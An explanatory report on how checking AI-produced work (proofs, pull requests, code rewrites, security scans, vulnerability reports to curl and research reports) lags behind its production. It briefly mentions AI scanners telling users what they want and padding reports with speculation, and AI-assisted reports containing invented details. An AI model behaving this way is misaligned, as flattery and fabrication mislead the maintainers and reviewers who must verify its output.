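People still have to check the specification when AI writes the proofs. Succinct, a cryptography company, used Claude to write machine-checked proofs of results from a research paper. The company reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that it never caught the model cheating, for example by quietly adding an axiom. The problems it describes were in the trusted base, which people have to read because the proof assistant cannot check whether it expresses what they meant. One mistake there made a theorem weaker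 than the one in the paper, and the proof assistant did not flag the mistake because the weaker theorem was also true. Succinct found most such problems only after building a tool that made the material easier for reviewers to read. It now recommends writing the trusted base by hand and using AI only for the proofs.

This still saves the checker a lot of work. A person who trusts Isabelle can read seL4's 4,900-line abstract specification and let the machine check the 200,000 lines of proof. But AI reduces the work of writing code as well as proofs, so checking code may still take more work than producing it.

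### Reviewing code that AI writes

Very little software comes with a proof. Most teams rely on tests and on code review, in which a colleague reads each pull request (a proposed change) before it joins the shared code. Review usually takes much less time than a proof and provides much less confidence, but it can still fall behind when AI speeds up the writing of code.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work, and each active developer was using about $856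 of Claude Code a month, or roughly $19 per pull request, excluding staff time.

The company's total number of pull requests grew even faster, to 3.1 times the earlier level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review, and their median length rose from 35 changed lines to 61. The company handled the extra work mainly by automating review. The share of pull requests that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

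Percentages show only part of the change because the total grew so much. Of every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review and 39 had a written comment from a reviewer. By April 2026 there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and of those 310, about 99 had no human review and 65 had a written comment. Reviewers were commenting on more pull requests than before, but the number with no human review was about nine times as high.

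He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it drifted down from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier one fell slightly. They take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but say they cannot rule out slower damage. Their caution is justified, because the merge rate is weaker evidence of quality when reviews have become lighter, and developers undo a change only if someone notices that it causes a problem. Users of the seL4 kernel, for example, had run it for some time without finding 144 of its defects.

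Bug fixes also grew faster than other work. The researchers estimate that at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer made 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They had no records showing whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is mildly reassuring.

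The study does not establish exactly how much of the increase came from AI, because developers chose when to start using it. Comparing each developer's output with their own earlier output, and adjusting for changes that affected everyone, gives a more cautious estimate of 1.46 times. Some other methods give lower estimates. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and put no limit on spending, so He and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Whatever the cause of the increase, reviewers had more pull requests to deal with.

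Developers can also merge more changes without delivering more useful software. He and colleagues found no sign that developers were reaching the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but they note that none of their checks measures how much the added code accomplishes.

### Rewriting software that already has tests

Checking is much cheaper when someone has already written the tests. The data transfer program curl has thousands of them. In 2026 at least two groups released AI-assisted rewrites of curl in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. In *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (2026), curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg reports that one group claims to have spent 8,600 dollars. He counted 185,000 lines of C in the original and 340,000 lines of Rust in the rewrite, so the claimed spending comes to about two and a half cents per line of Rust. The seL4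 team spent 362 dollars per line, but that figure includes a proof and people's working time.

The price is low because curl's developers had already done much of the work that checking requires. Stenberg points to the thorough documentation, the test cases and the hundreds of existing programs that use curl, and he notes that AI models have trained on the code for years. An AI agent can translate the code, run the tests and correct the translation until they pass. Anyone can also give the original program and the translation the same input and compare the results.

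Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, had a similar advantage when its creator, Jarred Sumner, ported it to Rust in July 2026. Many of its tests are JavaScript programs, so they can check Bun whatever language it is written in.

Passing the tests shows only that a rewrite behaves correctly in the situations the tests cover. Showing that the old and new programs behave the same in every situation would need something like the seL4 proof. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass automatic tests, which suggests that tests can miss a lot, though a test suite as extensive as curl's should do better than most.

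Tests also go out of date. In the roughly three weeks that the agents spent on the conversion, Stenberg's team merged over 300 changes into curl, including just over 200 bug fixes that the rewrites lack. He doubts that the rewrites will keep up. He has a stake in the comparison because he leads the original project, but anyone maintaining a rewrite does have to keep deciding which new fixes to copy and checking whether they work in the new code.

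Curl's tests also miss security flaws. By November 2026 the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, none of which the tests had caught in time. Stenberg judges that a memory-safe language such as Rust would most likely have prevented 14 of them. Rust's compiler can check for this kind of error for every possible input with little effort, because it rejects code that could misuse memory unless a programmer has marked the code as an exception. Stenberg concludes that a Rust version of curl would still have had the other 67. That is probably right for a close translation, which would copy mistakes in the program's logic. A rewrite that departs further from the original might avoid some of the 67, but it could also add new vulnerabilities that curl's tests were never designed to catch.

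## Security audits of large codebases

A security audit is a search for vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker do something the program's owners never meant to allow. Ordinary tests mostly check that a program does what it should, so they miss many of these flaws, as curl's tests did. Organisations therefore pay specialists to look for them, and AI systems now do a growing share of this work.

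### What auditors do

An audit usually starts with a threat model, a description of who might attack the program, which parts they could reach and what they must not be able to do. Peter Stöckli, a security researcher at GitHub, describes his team's process in the Help Net Security interview *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026). AI agents list the program's components, the points where outside data can enter and the actions open to users. For most of these, they also record what the developers intended. Intent matters because a function that runs commands is harmless in a library made for that purpose, but is an exploitable vulnerability if nobody intended it to run commands and untrusted data can reach it.

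The auditors then search the code for places where it departs from those intentions, such as a page that lacks the permission check found on similar pages. The next step is triage, deciding which suspicions are real and how serious they are. Someone has to reproduce each problem, work out whether an attacker could reach it, and check whether anyone has already reported it. Auditors send the confirmed flaws to the developers, ideally with a proof of concept, a demonstration that the problem occurs.

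A proof of concept is checkable evidence that a vulnerability exists, but the client usually wants to know whether the program is safe once the developers have fixed every vulnerability the audit found.

### Why an audit cannot show that nothing remains

The claim that no vulnerability remains covers every possible attack, but auditors can try only a finite number. An audit that finds nothing more may still have missed something. Even a formal proof like seL4's covers only what is in its specification, and nobody has a complete list of the ways to misuse a large program.

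Suppose a program has ten serious flaws and an audit has an 80% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The audit will find eight on average, but the chance that it finds all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. An attacker needs only one of the flaws it missed. The defender has to search all the code because the remaining flaws could be anywhere, while the attacker can search only a part that looks promising.

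Defenders can rarely search all their code. According to MeriTalk's *Microsoft Offers Government Access to AI Security Scanner*, US agencies have more code that needs close analysis than they can scan, so they choose which software to review by its importance to their work. An audit, like a proof, applies to only one version of a program. Microsoft observes in *Beyond the benchmark* that security reviews happen at fixed moments while the code changes every day.

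Human audits are expensive even for programs of moderate size. In 2016 five testers from the security firm Cure53 examined curl for twenty days and reported 23 problems. Together they had at most 100 working days for more than 100,000 lines of code, so to read all of it, each would have had to cover over 1,000 lines a day. At a salary of $150,000 a year, 100 days of work costs about $58,000, and a consultancy charges clients more than it pays in salaries.

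*High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides from October, describes curl as one of the most widely scrutinised and audited codebases in the world. Even so, serious flaws have remained in it for years. In March 2020 the project released a version with a memory error in the code that connects through a certain type of proxy. The developers kept reviewing and testing curl, and in 2022 the security firm Trail of Bits spent several hundred hours auditing it. Nobody reported the error until the autumn of 2023, about three and a half years after its release.

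### The 315-dollar scan

An AI system can read far more than 1,000 lines a day. In a Contrast Security blog test quoted in Stenberg's slides, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scanned a business application with 1.8 million lines of code in seven hours, at a cost of $315. It produced 3,560 findings and rated 1,000 of them as high severity. Anthropic has since replaced that model with stronger ones.

In the slides, Contrast puts the cost of triage at $128,000, not including fixes. According to SC Media's *AI security’s cost bottleneck isn’t tokens*, Contrast assumed that a security engineer on $150,000 a year would spend half an hour on each finding. That makes 1,780 hours, or most of a working year, at about $72 an hour. Checking each finding would therefore cost $36, about 400 times the 9 cents the scan cost per finding.

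The $315 is a bill, but the $128,000 is a projection, and this difference can get lost when others repeat the numbers. Help Net Security's *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (2026), for example, presents both as what the work cost. The half hour is a guess at an average. An engineer can dismiss some findings at a glance, while Stenberg's slides give "hours to days per issue" for the reports that reach curl.

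Contrast Security also has an interest in the result, because it sells tools that monitor applications while they run and presents them as the alternative to AI scanning. On a sales page, it multiplies the $128,000 by 50 codebases to get $6.4 million of labour. The firm chose an application that had already been through years of other scanners, bug bounties and annual attack tests, which probably left fewer real flaws to find and so raised the share of false alarms.

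The exact ratio is therefore unreliable, but triage very likely costs more than the scan. Even at one minute per finding, triage would cost about $4,300, nearly fourteen times the price of the scan. Checking only the 1,000 high-severity findings at half an hour each would cost about $36,000.

Checking only those would also be risky, because the severity ratings were unstable. When Contrast ran the same scanner three times on a smaller codebase of 50,000 lines, some findings that recurred had a different severity the next time. The runs agreed on only about 17% of the findings. With Claude Security, a scanning product built on a stronger model, agreement was 25%. When Contrast ran three different AI scanners on the same code, they agreed on 5%.

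Contrast's overlap figures count real and false findings together. If most of the findings were real, the low overlap would mean that each run missed most of what the others found, and further runs would probably find more. If most were false, the scanner raised different false alarms each time. Either way, a single scan is weak evidence that code is safe, and each repeat adds more findings to triage.

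Contrast also tried using AI for the triage, giving 523 findings from the smaller codebase to a panel of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The panel confirmed 14.9% as real and marked 57%, roughly 300 findings, for human review. About half of those turned out to be false alarms. Contrast estimated that scanning the large application with many cooperating agents would cost between $43,000 and $107,000, so some of the money saved on labour would go to computing.

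### Anthropic's scan of open-source software

In the largest published example of the same imbalance, Anthropic used its models, mainly Claude Mythos Preview, to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read and reuse open-source code, and volunteers maintain much of it. *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the first results, from 22 May, which the Atlantic Council and others were still citing in June. Anthropic also keeps a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), with figures up to 2 November.

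| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reports sent without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws that maintainers had patched | 97 | 629 |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a model produced, before anyone has checked it. Six outside security firms do most of the checking. They reproduce the problem, reassess its severity and write a report for the maintainers. By November they had reviewed 6,376 candidates, or about one in six, and confirmed 6,009 of them (94.2%).

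These findings are much better than the ones Contrast describes. One of them, in a cryptography library with a good reputation for security, would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. However, the confirmed rate may differ for the other 31,590 findings, because Anthropic has the most serious-looking ones reviewed first. The rate also includes duplicates of known bugs and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix.

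Even with good findings, the reviewers are falling further behind. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that on 8 October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had manually reviewed about 6,000. Over the next three and a half weeks, the models added as many as 9,000 candidates, while reviewers checked only a few hundred more. Anthropic described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

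Anthropic has handed some of the triage to maintainers. Some maintainers asked to receive every report, and by November 63% of all reports had gone out without outside review. Others had asked Anthropic to slow down so they had more time to write patches. Serious flaws found by the scan took two weeks to patch on average.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck is more critical. Anthropic publishes a ledger with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Garrity counted 7,349 entries in November, of which 1,654 were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn. He found only 217 marked as fixed, compared with Anthropic's count of 629. Anthropic includes fixes that maintainers released without announcing them, which may explain part of the gap. Garrity is right that duplicates are a problem. Anthropic acknowledges in *About this dashboard* (2026) that it lowered three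 of its totals in November after finding that many reports repeated its own earlier ones.

Maintainers also sometimes fix a flaw before the report reaches them. In an earlier analysis, VulnCheck found 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched by the time Anthropic told them. Maintainers don't accept every report, either. Stenberg judged that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic did not describe vulnerabilities.

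Trail of Bits, the firm that audited curl, publishes similar counts for its own AI-assisted work on 70 open-source codebases. It had reported 2,036 potential bugs. Maintainers had merged fixes for 466, and fixes for another 213 were awaiting their approval. The firm labels the other 1,357 "reported + confirmed", but that number is the total minus the fixes, and the total includes reports closed during triage, so the label seems to mean reports without a fix yet. The 466 merged fixes, 23% of the reports, are the most reliable count because a maintainer accepted each one.

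### Triage as the bottleneck

Filippo Valsorda, who formerly led the Go programming language's security team, recalls in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that he used to tell new colleagues to treat vulnerability reports differently from ordinary complaints. Maintainers may ignore a complaint, but someone who privately reported a vulnerability was giving them scarce knowledge and time to act on it. Valsorda argues that neither is worth much now that anyone can get similar findings from a language model. The hard part is deciding which findings are real, and a stranger can't help with that because the maintainers have no reason to trust their judgement.

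Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimates in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular project used to receive two or three security reports a week, while some now get hundreds at once. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) cites a survey by the security firm ProjectDiscovery in which nearly half of security teams at organisations with 5,000 or more employees closed or postponed findings without fully verifying them, and gave lack of time as the reason.

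More accurate scanners don't necessarily reduce the work of checking findings. Anthropic reports that the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview and considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Yet Cloudflare's security chief, Grant Bourzikas, told CyberScoop that AI scanners had made triage worse, partly because they tend to supply what the user asks for and fill reports with speculation. These accounts can both be true, at least of different scanners. If a person submits ten findings and three are false, the checker has three to dismiss, but if a scanner submits 1,000 and 10% are false, the checker has 100.

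Valsorda also thinks attackers probably face the same bottleneck. They have to sort through false findings too, but they can stop at the first finding that works. Defenders have to go through the whole list, so a long list of unchecked findings makes more work for them.

Triage is less of an obstacle for organisations that employ people who know the code. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic says its business customers used Claude Security to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and that this was fast because the companies were fixing their own software. The figure comes from the product's seller, but the explanation is reasonable.

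### Filtering findings before maintainers see them

Settling in advance what counts as a vulnerability can save maintainers time. In August 2026 the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many widely used open-source projects, scanned 230 codebases in three days. Before the scans, 75 project committees had written threat models describing which parts of their software mattered most and which risks they had already accepted, and the foundation's security team reviewed each one. Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) reports that scans with a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less and let maintainers leave out findings on matters they had already decided. The projects can reuse their threat models for the next scan.

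In a pilot announced in November 2026, GitHub and its parent company Microsoft filtered AI findings themselves. They reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026). If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than one finding in twenty became a report.

The pilot used MDASH, Microsoft's scanning system, which runs more than 100 specialised AI agents. *Microsoft's MDASH AI System Finds 16 Windows Flaws Fixed in Patch Tuesday* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how it works. "Auditor" agents flag possible flaws, and "debater" agents try to refute them. The system then merges findings that describe the same problem and tries to prove that each remaining flaw is real by triggering it.

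The Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 (2026) reports in *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* that GitHub's security team then removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers checked by hand that the problems were real and worked out a fix for each. This took about two days per project on average, or twelve days for all six. That is about an hour of checking per report sent if one researcher handled each project, or closer to seven hours if all seven worked on every project.

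Even seven people working for twelve days have about 670 hours, which is too few to spend half an hour on each of 2,000 findings. Either the software had removed most of the false findings, or people dismissed them much faster than Contrast assumed.

By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws and included 14 of those fixes in official releases. At least 55 of the reports (56%) therefore held up, and some of the other 44 may describe real flaws that nobody had fixed yet. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) gives a similar figure for Microsoft's work on the Linux kernel, with 38 merged fixes from 59 reports, or 64%. Stöckli puts the fix rate for his team's reports at 95%. His team checks every report by hand, includes a proof of concept and stays in contact with the maintainers to help test the fix.

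A maintainer of ImageMagick, one of the six projects, said that reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour, and that the checked reports with suggested fixes made this much quicker. A maintainer of Netty, another of the six, thinks fixing bugs is harder than finding them. Stenberg, by contrast, finds that for curl, assessing a report takes most of the time and the fix is usually quick. A suggested fix would therefore help Netty more than curl, but both benefit when someone else has removed the false alarms.

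Filtering can also remove real flaws. Microsoft tested MDASH on a benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities and reports that the system missed 52. In ten of those cases, it had found the flaw but rejected it as a false alarm, sometimes because the first agent's description was too vague for the next agent to confirm. In another 34, it could not produce a working demonstration. These numbers are small, but the benchmark supplies a description of each flaw, which a real audit does not have. The maintainers in the pilot could check the 99 reports they received, but someone would have to triage the thousands of discarded findings as well to learn how many were real flaws.

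## Vulnerability reports sent to the curl project

Most of the reports that reach curl come straight from strangers, unlike those in Microsoft's pilot, which someone else had checked before the maintainers received them. A security team of about seven people has to decide which ones are real. Curl runs in an estimated 30 billion installations, so missing a serious flaw could do a lot of harm. Daniel Stenberg has described the reports in blog posts and newsletters for years. He gives only the project's side, but the project also publishes most closed reports, so others can check its verdicts.

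### The paid programme

In April 2019 curl began paying people who reported vulnerabilities through HackerOne, a website that handles such reports. Stenberg announced the end of the payments in January 2026. By then the programme had uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out over 100,000 dollars, or roughly 1,150 dollars per vulnerability.

The programme always attracted false reports. By the start of 2024 it had received 415 reports, of which 64 (15%) described vulnerabilities, 77 mostly described ordinary bugs, and 274 described neither. Many of the worthless ones came from people who had searched the code for suspicious patterns and hoped for a reward. The team could usually reject these quickly.

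Language models made it much easier to write a plausible report. In a talk covered by LWN, a news site about open-source software, Stenberg said that reporters once had to put a lot of time and effort into a report. In 2025 the share of reports confirmed as real vulnerabilities fell below 5%. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that the project had received an average of about two reports a week up to July, so roughly 50 reports had yielded two or three real vulnerabilities.

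Stenberg classed about 20% of the reports as "AI slop", meaning worthless reports that were obviously generated with AI. These can't explain the whole fall in the confirmed rate. If the other reports had been as good as before, the rate would have dropped only from 15% to 12%, so they must have become worse too. Stenberg suspects that AI had misled many of their writers without leaving clear signs. He also wondered whether researchers had already found the easy flaws, but that now looks less likely to be the main reason, because curl confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 up to November, nearly as many as the paid programme's total for almost seven years.

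### Refuting a false report

One of the best-described false reports dates from 28 December 2023, well before such reports reached their peak. A HackerOne user with a decent reputation reported a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes more data to an area of memory than fits there. The supposed error was in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections. The report was detailed and in good English, and it included a proposed fix.

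Stenberg read the code, found no overflow, and read it twice more. Nineteen minutes after first replying to the report, he asked the reporter where and how the overflow would happen. The answers contained more invented details. After several rounds of questions, he concluded there was no overflow and closed the report that afternoon. The replies showed several signs of having been written by a language model, but he could not be sure.

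He had dealt with another false report much faster that autumn. The sender claimed that details of an unpublished curl vulnerability had leaked online, and mentioned using Bard, then Google's chatbot. The report mixed up facts from older vulnerabilities, which he recognised more easily because he knew the sender had used Bard.

### The turn in spring 2026

Skilled people used AI to find real flaws in curl in 2025. In May, Stenberg wrote that the project had never received a valid report made with AI help. The first came in August from Google's Big Sleep team. In September, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of over 200 possible problems, most of which he had found with an AI-based code analyser called ZeroPath. Stenberg says the project made about 50 fixes from that list. Further lists from Rogers and another researcher brought the total to more than 400 suspected problems.

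From March 2026 the ordinary reports improved as well. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) reported in April that slop was no longer a problem and that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15 or 16%. More of the remaining reports described ordinary bugs. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, almost all of them written with some AI help. In one typical week, the team received seven reports and confirmed one, according to the 11 April 2026 issue of his newsletter, *Daniel's week*.

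By around mid-year the project was getting more than one report a day, four to five times as many as in 2024. Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on them, and for the first time his wife expressed concern about his hours. He felt the team had to keep up because any backlog might contain a serious flaw.

### Anthropic's scans

In May 2026 the project received a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities from a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model. After several hours of checking, the curl team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug.

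In September, an Anthropic researcher found a much more serious flaw using OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's service for scanning important open-source projects. The flaw was a memory error that could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading data to it. The attack needed an unlikely combination of conditions, but the curl team rated the flaw HIGH, the second most serious of curl's four levels. The report included everything needed to reproduce the attack, and Stenberg says the team confirmed the flaw within hours.

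Curl enrolled in the service at the end of October. On 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, along with 23 findings that the scanner had labelled as ordinary bugs. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team initially judged that five of the 45 were vulnerabilities (all of LOW severity), 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. That report had reversed safe and unsafe behaviour, so applying its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it described.

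The scanner had therefore found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases, but only five were vulnerabilities. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks they label bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. The team had recently raised its requirements for a LOW vulnerability, so some of the 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities earlier in the year. Many of the bugs were theoretical problems that no user had run into. Stenberg may reconsider curl's participation if future findings are equally trivial.

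### Checking hours per real vulnerability

The checking time to find one real vulnerability is the hours spent per report divided by the share of reports that are confirmed. Stenberg gives only rough times, so the table assumes two hours for every report. The last two columns count ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities.

| Reports | Confirmed rate | Hours per vulnerability | Share with a real bug of any kind | Hours per real bug |
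|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2024 | 15% | 13 | 34% | 5.9 |
| 2025 | 5% | 40 | not given | not given |
| Spring 2026 | 15% | 13 | about 58% | 3.4 |
| OSS-Scanner, November 2026 | 11% | 18 | 91% | 2.2 |

OSS-Scanner's reports do worse than the others from 2026 if only vulnerabilities count, but better if all bugs count. Fixing bugs that nobody has encountered still improves curl, but few of those fixes justify the interruption to other work that a security report causes.

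Two hours per report is probably too low. In July 2025 Stenberg wrote that each report occupied three or four people, often for half an hour each and sometimes for up to three hours. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, or 30 to 240 hours per vulnerability if 5% of reports are confirmed. The time per report may also have changed since then. If reports in 2026 took six hours to check instead of two, each vulnerability would again take 40 hours, and the recovery in the confirmed rate would have saved no time.

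The total load grew even if the time per report stayed the same. At two hours each, seven reports a week take 14 hours, up from seven hours in 2025. Some members of the team might have only three hours a week for curl. For each real vulnerability, someone also has to write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code and publish an advisory that explains it to users. With twice as many reports and three times the share confirmed, the team has about six times as many vulnerabilities to handle.

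### Why a better report can take longer to check

One demonstration can confirm a report, but rejecting it means ruling out the flaw under all conditions. A crude report often contains an obvious mistake that is enough to reject it, such as facts from the wrong vulnerability. A more polished report has fewer such mistakes, so the checker has to study the code. Stenberg wrote in early 2024 that the better a worthless report looks, the longer it takes to reject.

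Reporters now often include a working demonstration, which AI has made much easier to produce. The team then doesn't have to work out whether the reported behaviour happens, but someone still has to decide whether it is a security problem. In March 2022, for example, a reporter correctly showed that a server could break off a connection and leave curl running in an endless loop. Stenberg pointed out that any server can make a transfer last forever by sending no more data. The loop therefore seriously affected only applications that already allowed endless transfers, and he classed it as an ordinary bug, though the reporter disagreed.

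Stenberg himself sometimes finds these decisions hard. In *Daniel's week* of 18 April 2026, he describes confirming a vulnerability on a Friday afternoon and then deciding that it was just a bug. AI-written reports add to the difficulty when they rely on strange combinations of options that no real application is likely to use. The checker has to judge whether the reported behaviour, even if it is real, could ever hurt anyone.

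Longer reports also take more work to check. *Daniel's week* of 27 December 2025 mentions a report of 736 lines, and by late 2026 reports were routinely hundreds of lines long. By contrast, Stenberg and a colleague did most of the work on Rogers's first list of over 200 findings within a couple of days. If both worked ten hours a day, that is about 12 minutes per finding. Most of those findings were small coding mistakes, which an expert can judge quickly, and few were complete false alarms.

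### What the project tried

In May 2025 the project began asking every reporter whether they had used AI and banning anyone who submitted slop. In his announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Stenberg promised that people who admitted using AI would get follow-up questions to test their understanding. By July the project was receiving more slop than ever. Banned users could open new accounts, and the disclosure rule relied on honest answers. The rule has since lost most of its value as a filter, because every report in recent months has involved AI to some extent.

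Publicity did not stop the false reports either. The project published such reports and kept a public list of AI slop, which had 21 entries by mid-July 2025, and Stenberg threatened to ridicule offenders publicly. The team still received nine reports in the last full week of December and confirmed one of them. Stenberg had noticed that many reporters seemed to believe they were helping, and people who think their report is correct have little reason to fear having it published.

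Some people suggested charging a fee that the project would refund for valid reports. Stenberg rejected this because international payments would create more work and a fee would deter some people with real findings.

When the payments stopped at the end of January 2026, the project also moved its reports from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub. *Daniel's week* of 12 February 2026 records fewer reports after the move, though some slop still arrived there. GitHub lacked features the team needed, including a way to publish rejected reports, so the project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without payments. The number of reports then rose above its earlier level, and their quality improved.

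The effect of ending payment is hard to separate from the effects of other changes. Within about two months the project stopped paying for reports and changed platform twice, and AI models were improving too. Better models probably explain much of the gain in quality, because maintainers of more than 20 other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend. That was an informal poll on social media, but Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation also dates the change to spring 2026.

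Stenberg suspects that money was a large part of the earlier problem, but the evidence is mixed. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid for reports, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that their report volumes stayed mostly flat or fell slightly while curl's rose sharply. Payment alone therefore can't explain why curl was affected so much more than the others.

In July 2026 the team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month, except from paying support customers. Stenberg (2026) says the relief was almost immediate, and the maintainers used the time for features, documentation and holidays. He expected a backlog of reports in August. Curl's next release came with ten vulnerability advisories, and the team prepared 22 for the following release in October. Some of that rise may have come from reports that people saved up during the break, but the models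 and the number of people using them were also changing.

Since 26 October, reporters have had to submit flaws of LOW or MEDIUM severity publicly on GitHub, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg hopes this will spread the work among more people, though he acknowledges that each report will take as much work as before. Serious flaws remain private because publishing a flaw gives attackers more time to exploit it before users receive the fix.

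The higher bar for LOW vulnerabilities saves the team from writing advisories for flaws that are very unlikely to hurt anyone. It does less to reduce checking, because someone still has to understand a report before deciding that it falls below the bar. The team can't dismiss all minor vulnerabilities, because another organisation could then register them in the public vulnerability catalogue. The change also lowers the confirmed rate even if the reports stay the same, so later rates will be harder to compare with earlier ones.

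### Linux, OpenSSL and Google

Other projects have also received more reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine, monthly reports and enquiries to the security inbox of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from about nine to roughly 70 by August 2026. This count does not separate valid reports from invalid ones.

Duplicate reports have been a major problem for the Linux kernel. In May 2026 its founder, Linus Torvalds, called the private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different researchers were finding the same flaws with the same AI tools. Each report may be correct, but someone still has to recognise it as a duplicate. Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program amid flood of invalid AI slop* reports that AI tools had pushed the kernel to a record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release. That figure is for vulnerabilities, not reports,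 so it can't be compared directly with curl's volume.

Google's experience looks more like curl's in 2025. Since 2022 Google has paid for reports of flaws in the open-source software it releases, such as the Go programming language. According to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026), in March the company responded to poor AI-generated reports by demanding stronger proof. On 1 October it stopped accepting new reports of product vulnerabilities under the programme. Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026) quotes Google's explanation that automated submissions had risen sharply and that the "vast majority" were not valid.

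By then curl had received almost no slop for months, but better models had not ended the problem everywhere. Google was still paying for reports while curl was not, which fits Stenberg's suspicion about money. The two projects may also define a bad report differently. In March, Google had complained about both invented bugs and real bugs with little effect on security. If it counts both as invalid, some of its rejected reports may resemble the 36 ordinary bugs from OSS-Scanner more than the false WebSocket report.

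Maintainers face a similar problem with proposed code changes. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Respondents estimated that about a quarter of the changes submitted to their projects were low in quality or AI-generated, rising to nearly a third in projects with more than 50 contributors. The survey combines the two categories, so some of those changes may be good. Three in four maintainers use AI to help check submissions. People who use AI estimated that it halves the time they spend writing code and cuts the time they spend reviewing it by just over 40%. At those rates, a contributor could write twice as many changes in the same time, while a reviewer could check only about 1.7 times as many.

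## Checking the claims and citations in AI research reports

A research report can make hundreds of claims, and proving one doesn't prove the rest, whereas a vulnerability report usually makes a single claim that a working demonstration can often settle. Deep research systems search many sources and quickly write long reports of this kind, with citations. *MemoNoveltyAgent* (2026), a preprint on judging the novelty of research papers, reports that OpenAI's deep research took about 18 minutes per run on average, though a run that stalled could take up to an hour and a quarter.

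### How a deep research system writes a report

AI systems that produce research reports often divide the work among several agents. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces mistakes through one such system. A planner writes a plan, and several researchers each write a note of about a page, usually with citations. A registry lists the web pages the agents have verified. A writer then writes the report from the plan, the notes and the registry.

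Mistakes can enter at every step. A researcher can misread a page, and the writer can drop a qualification from a note or attach the wrong citation to a sentence. The writer can also take a statement from the plan, which usually has no citations. The study's annotators compare each sentence of the report with the plan, notes and registry without opening the web pages. This reveals the writer's mistakes but not errors that were already in the notes.

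Sometimes a sentence has no source. Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, labels claims "LLM memory" when it finds no relevant passage for them. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) found such claims in one set of reports and almost none in a later set. A typical report had 74 to 78 citations in its text, many of them to the same publications.

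A reader who wants to rely on a report can check whether each source exists, whether it supports the sentence that cites it, whether the claim is true, and whether the report has left out something important. Each check usually takes more work than the one before.

### Invented references

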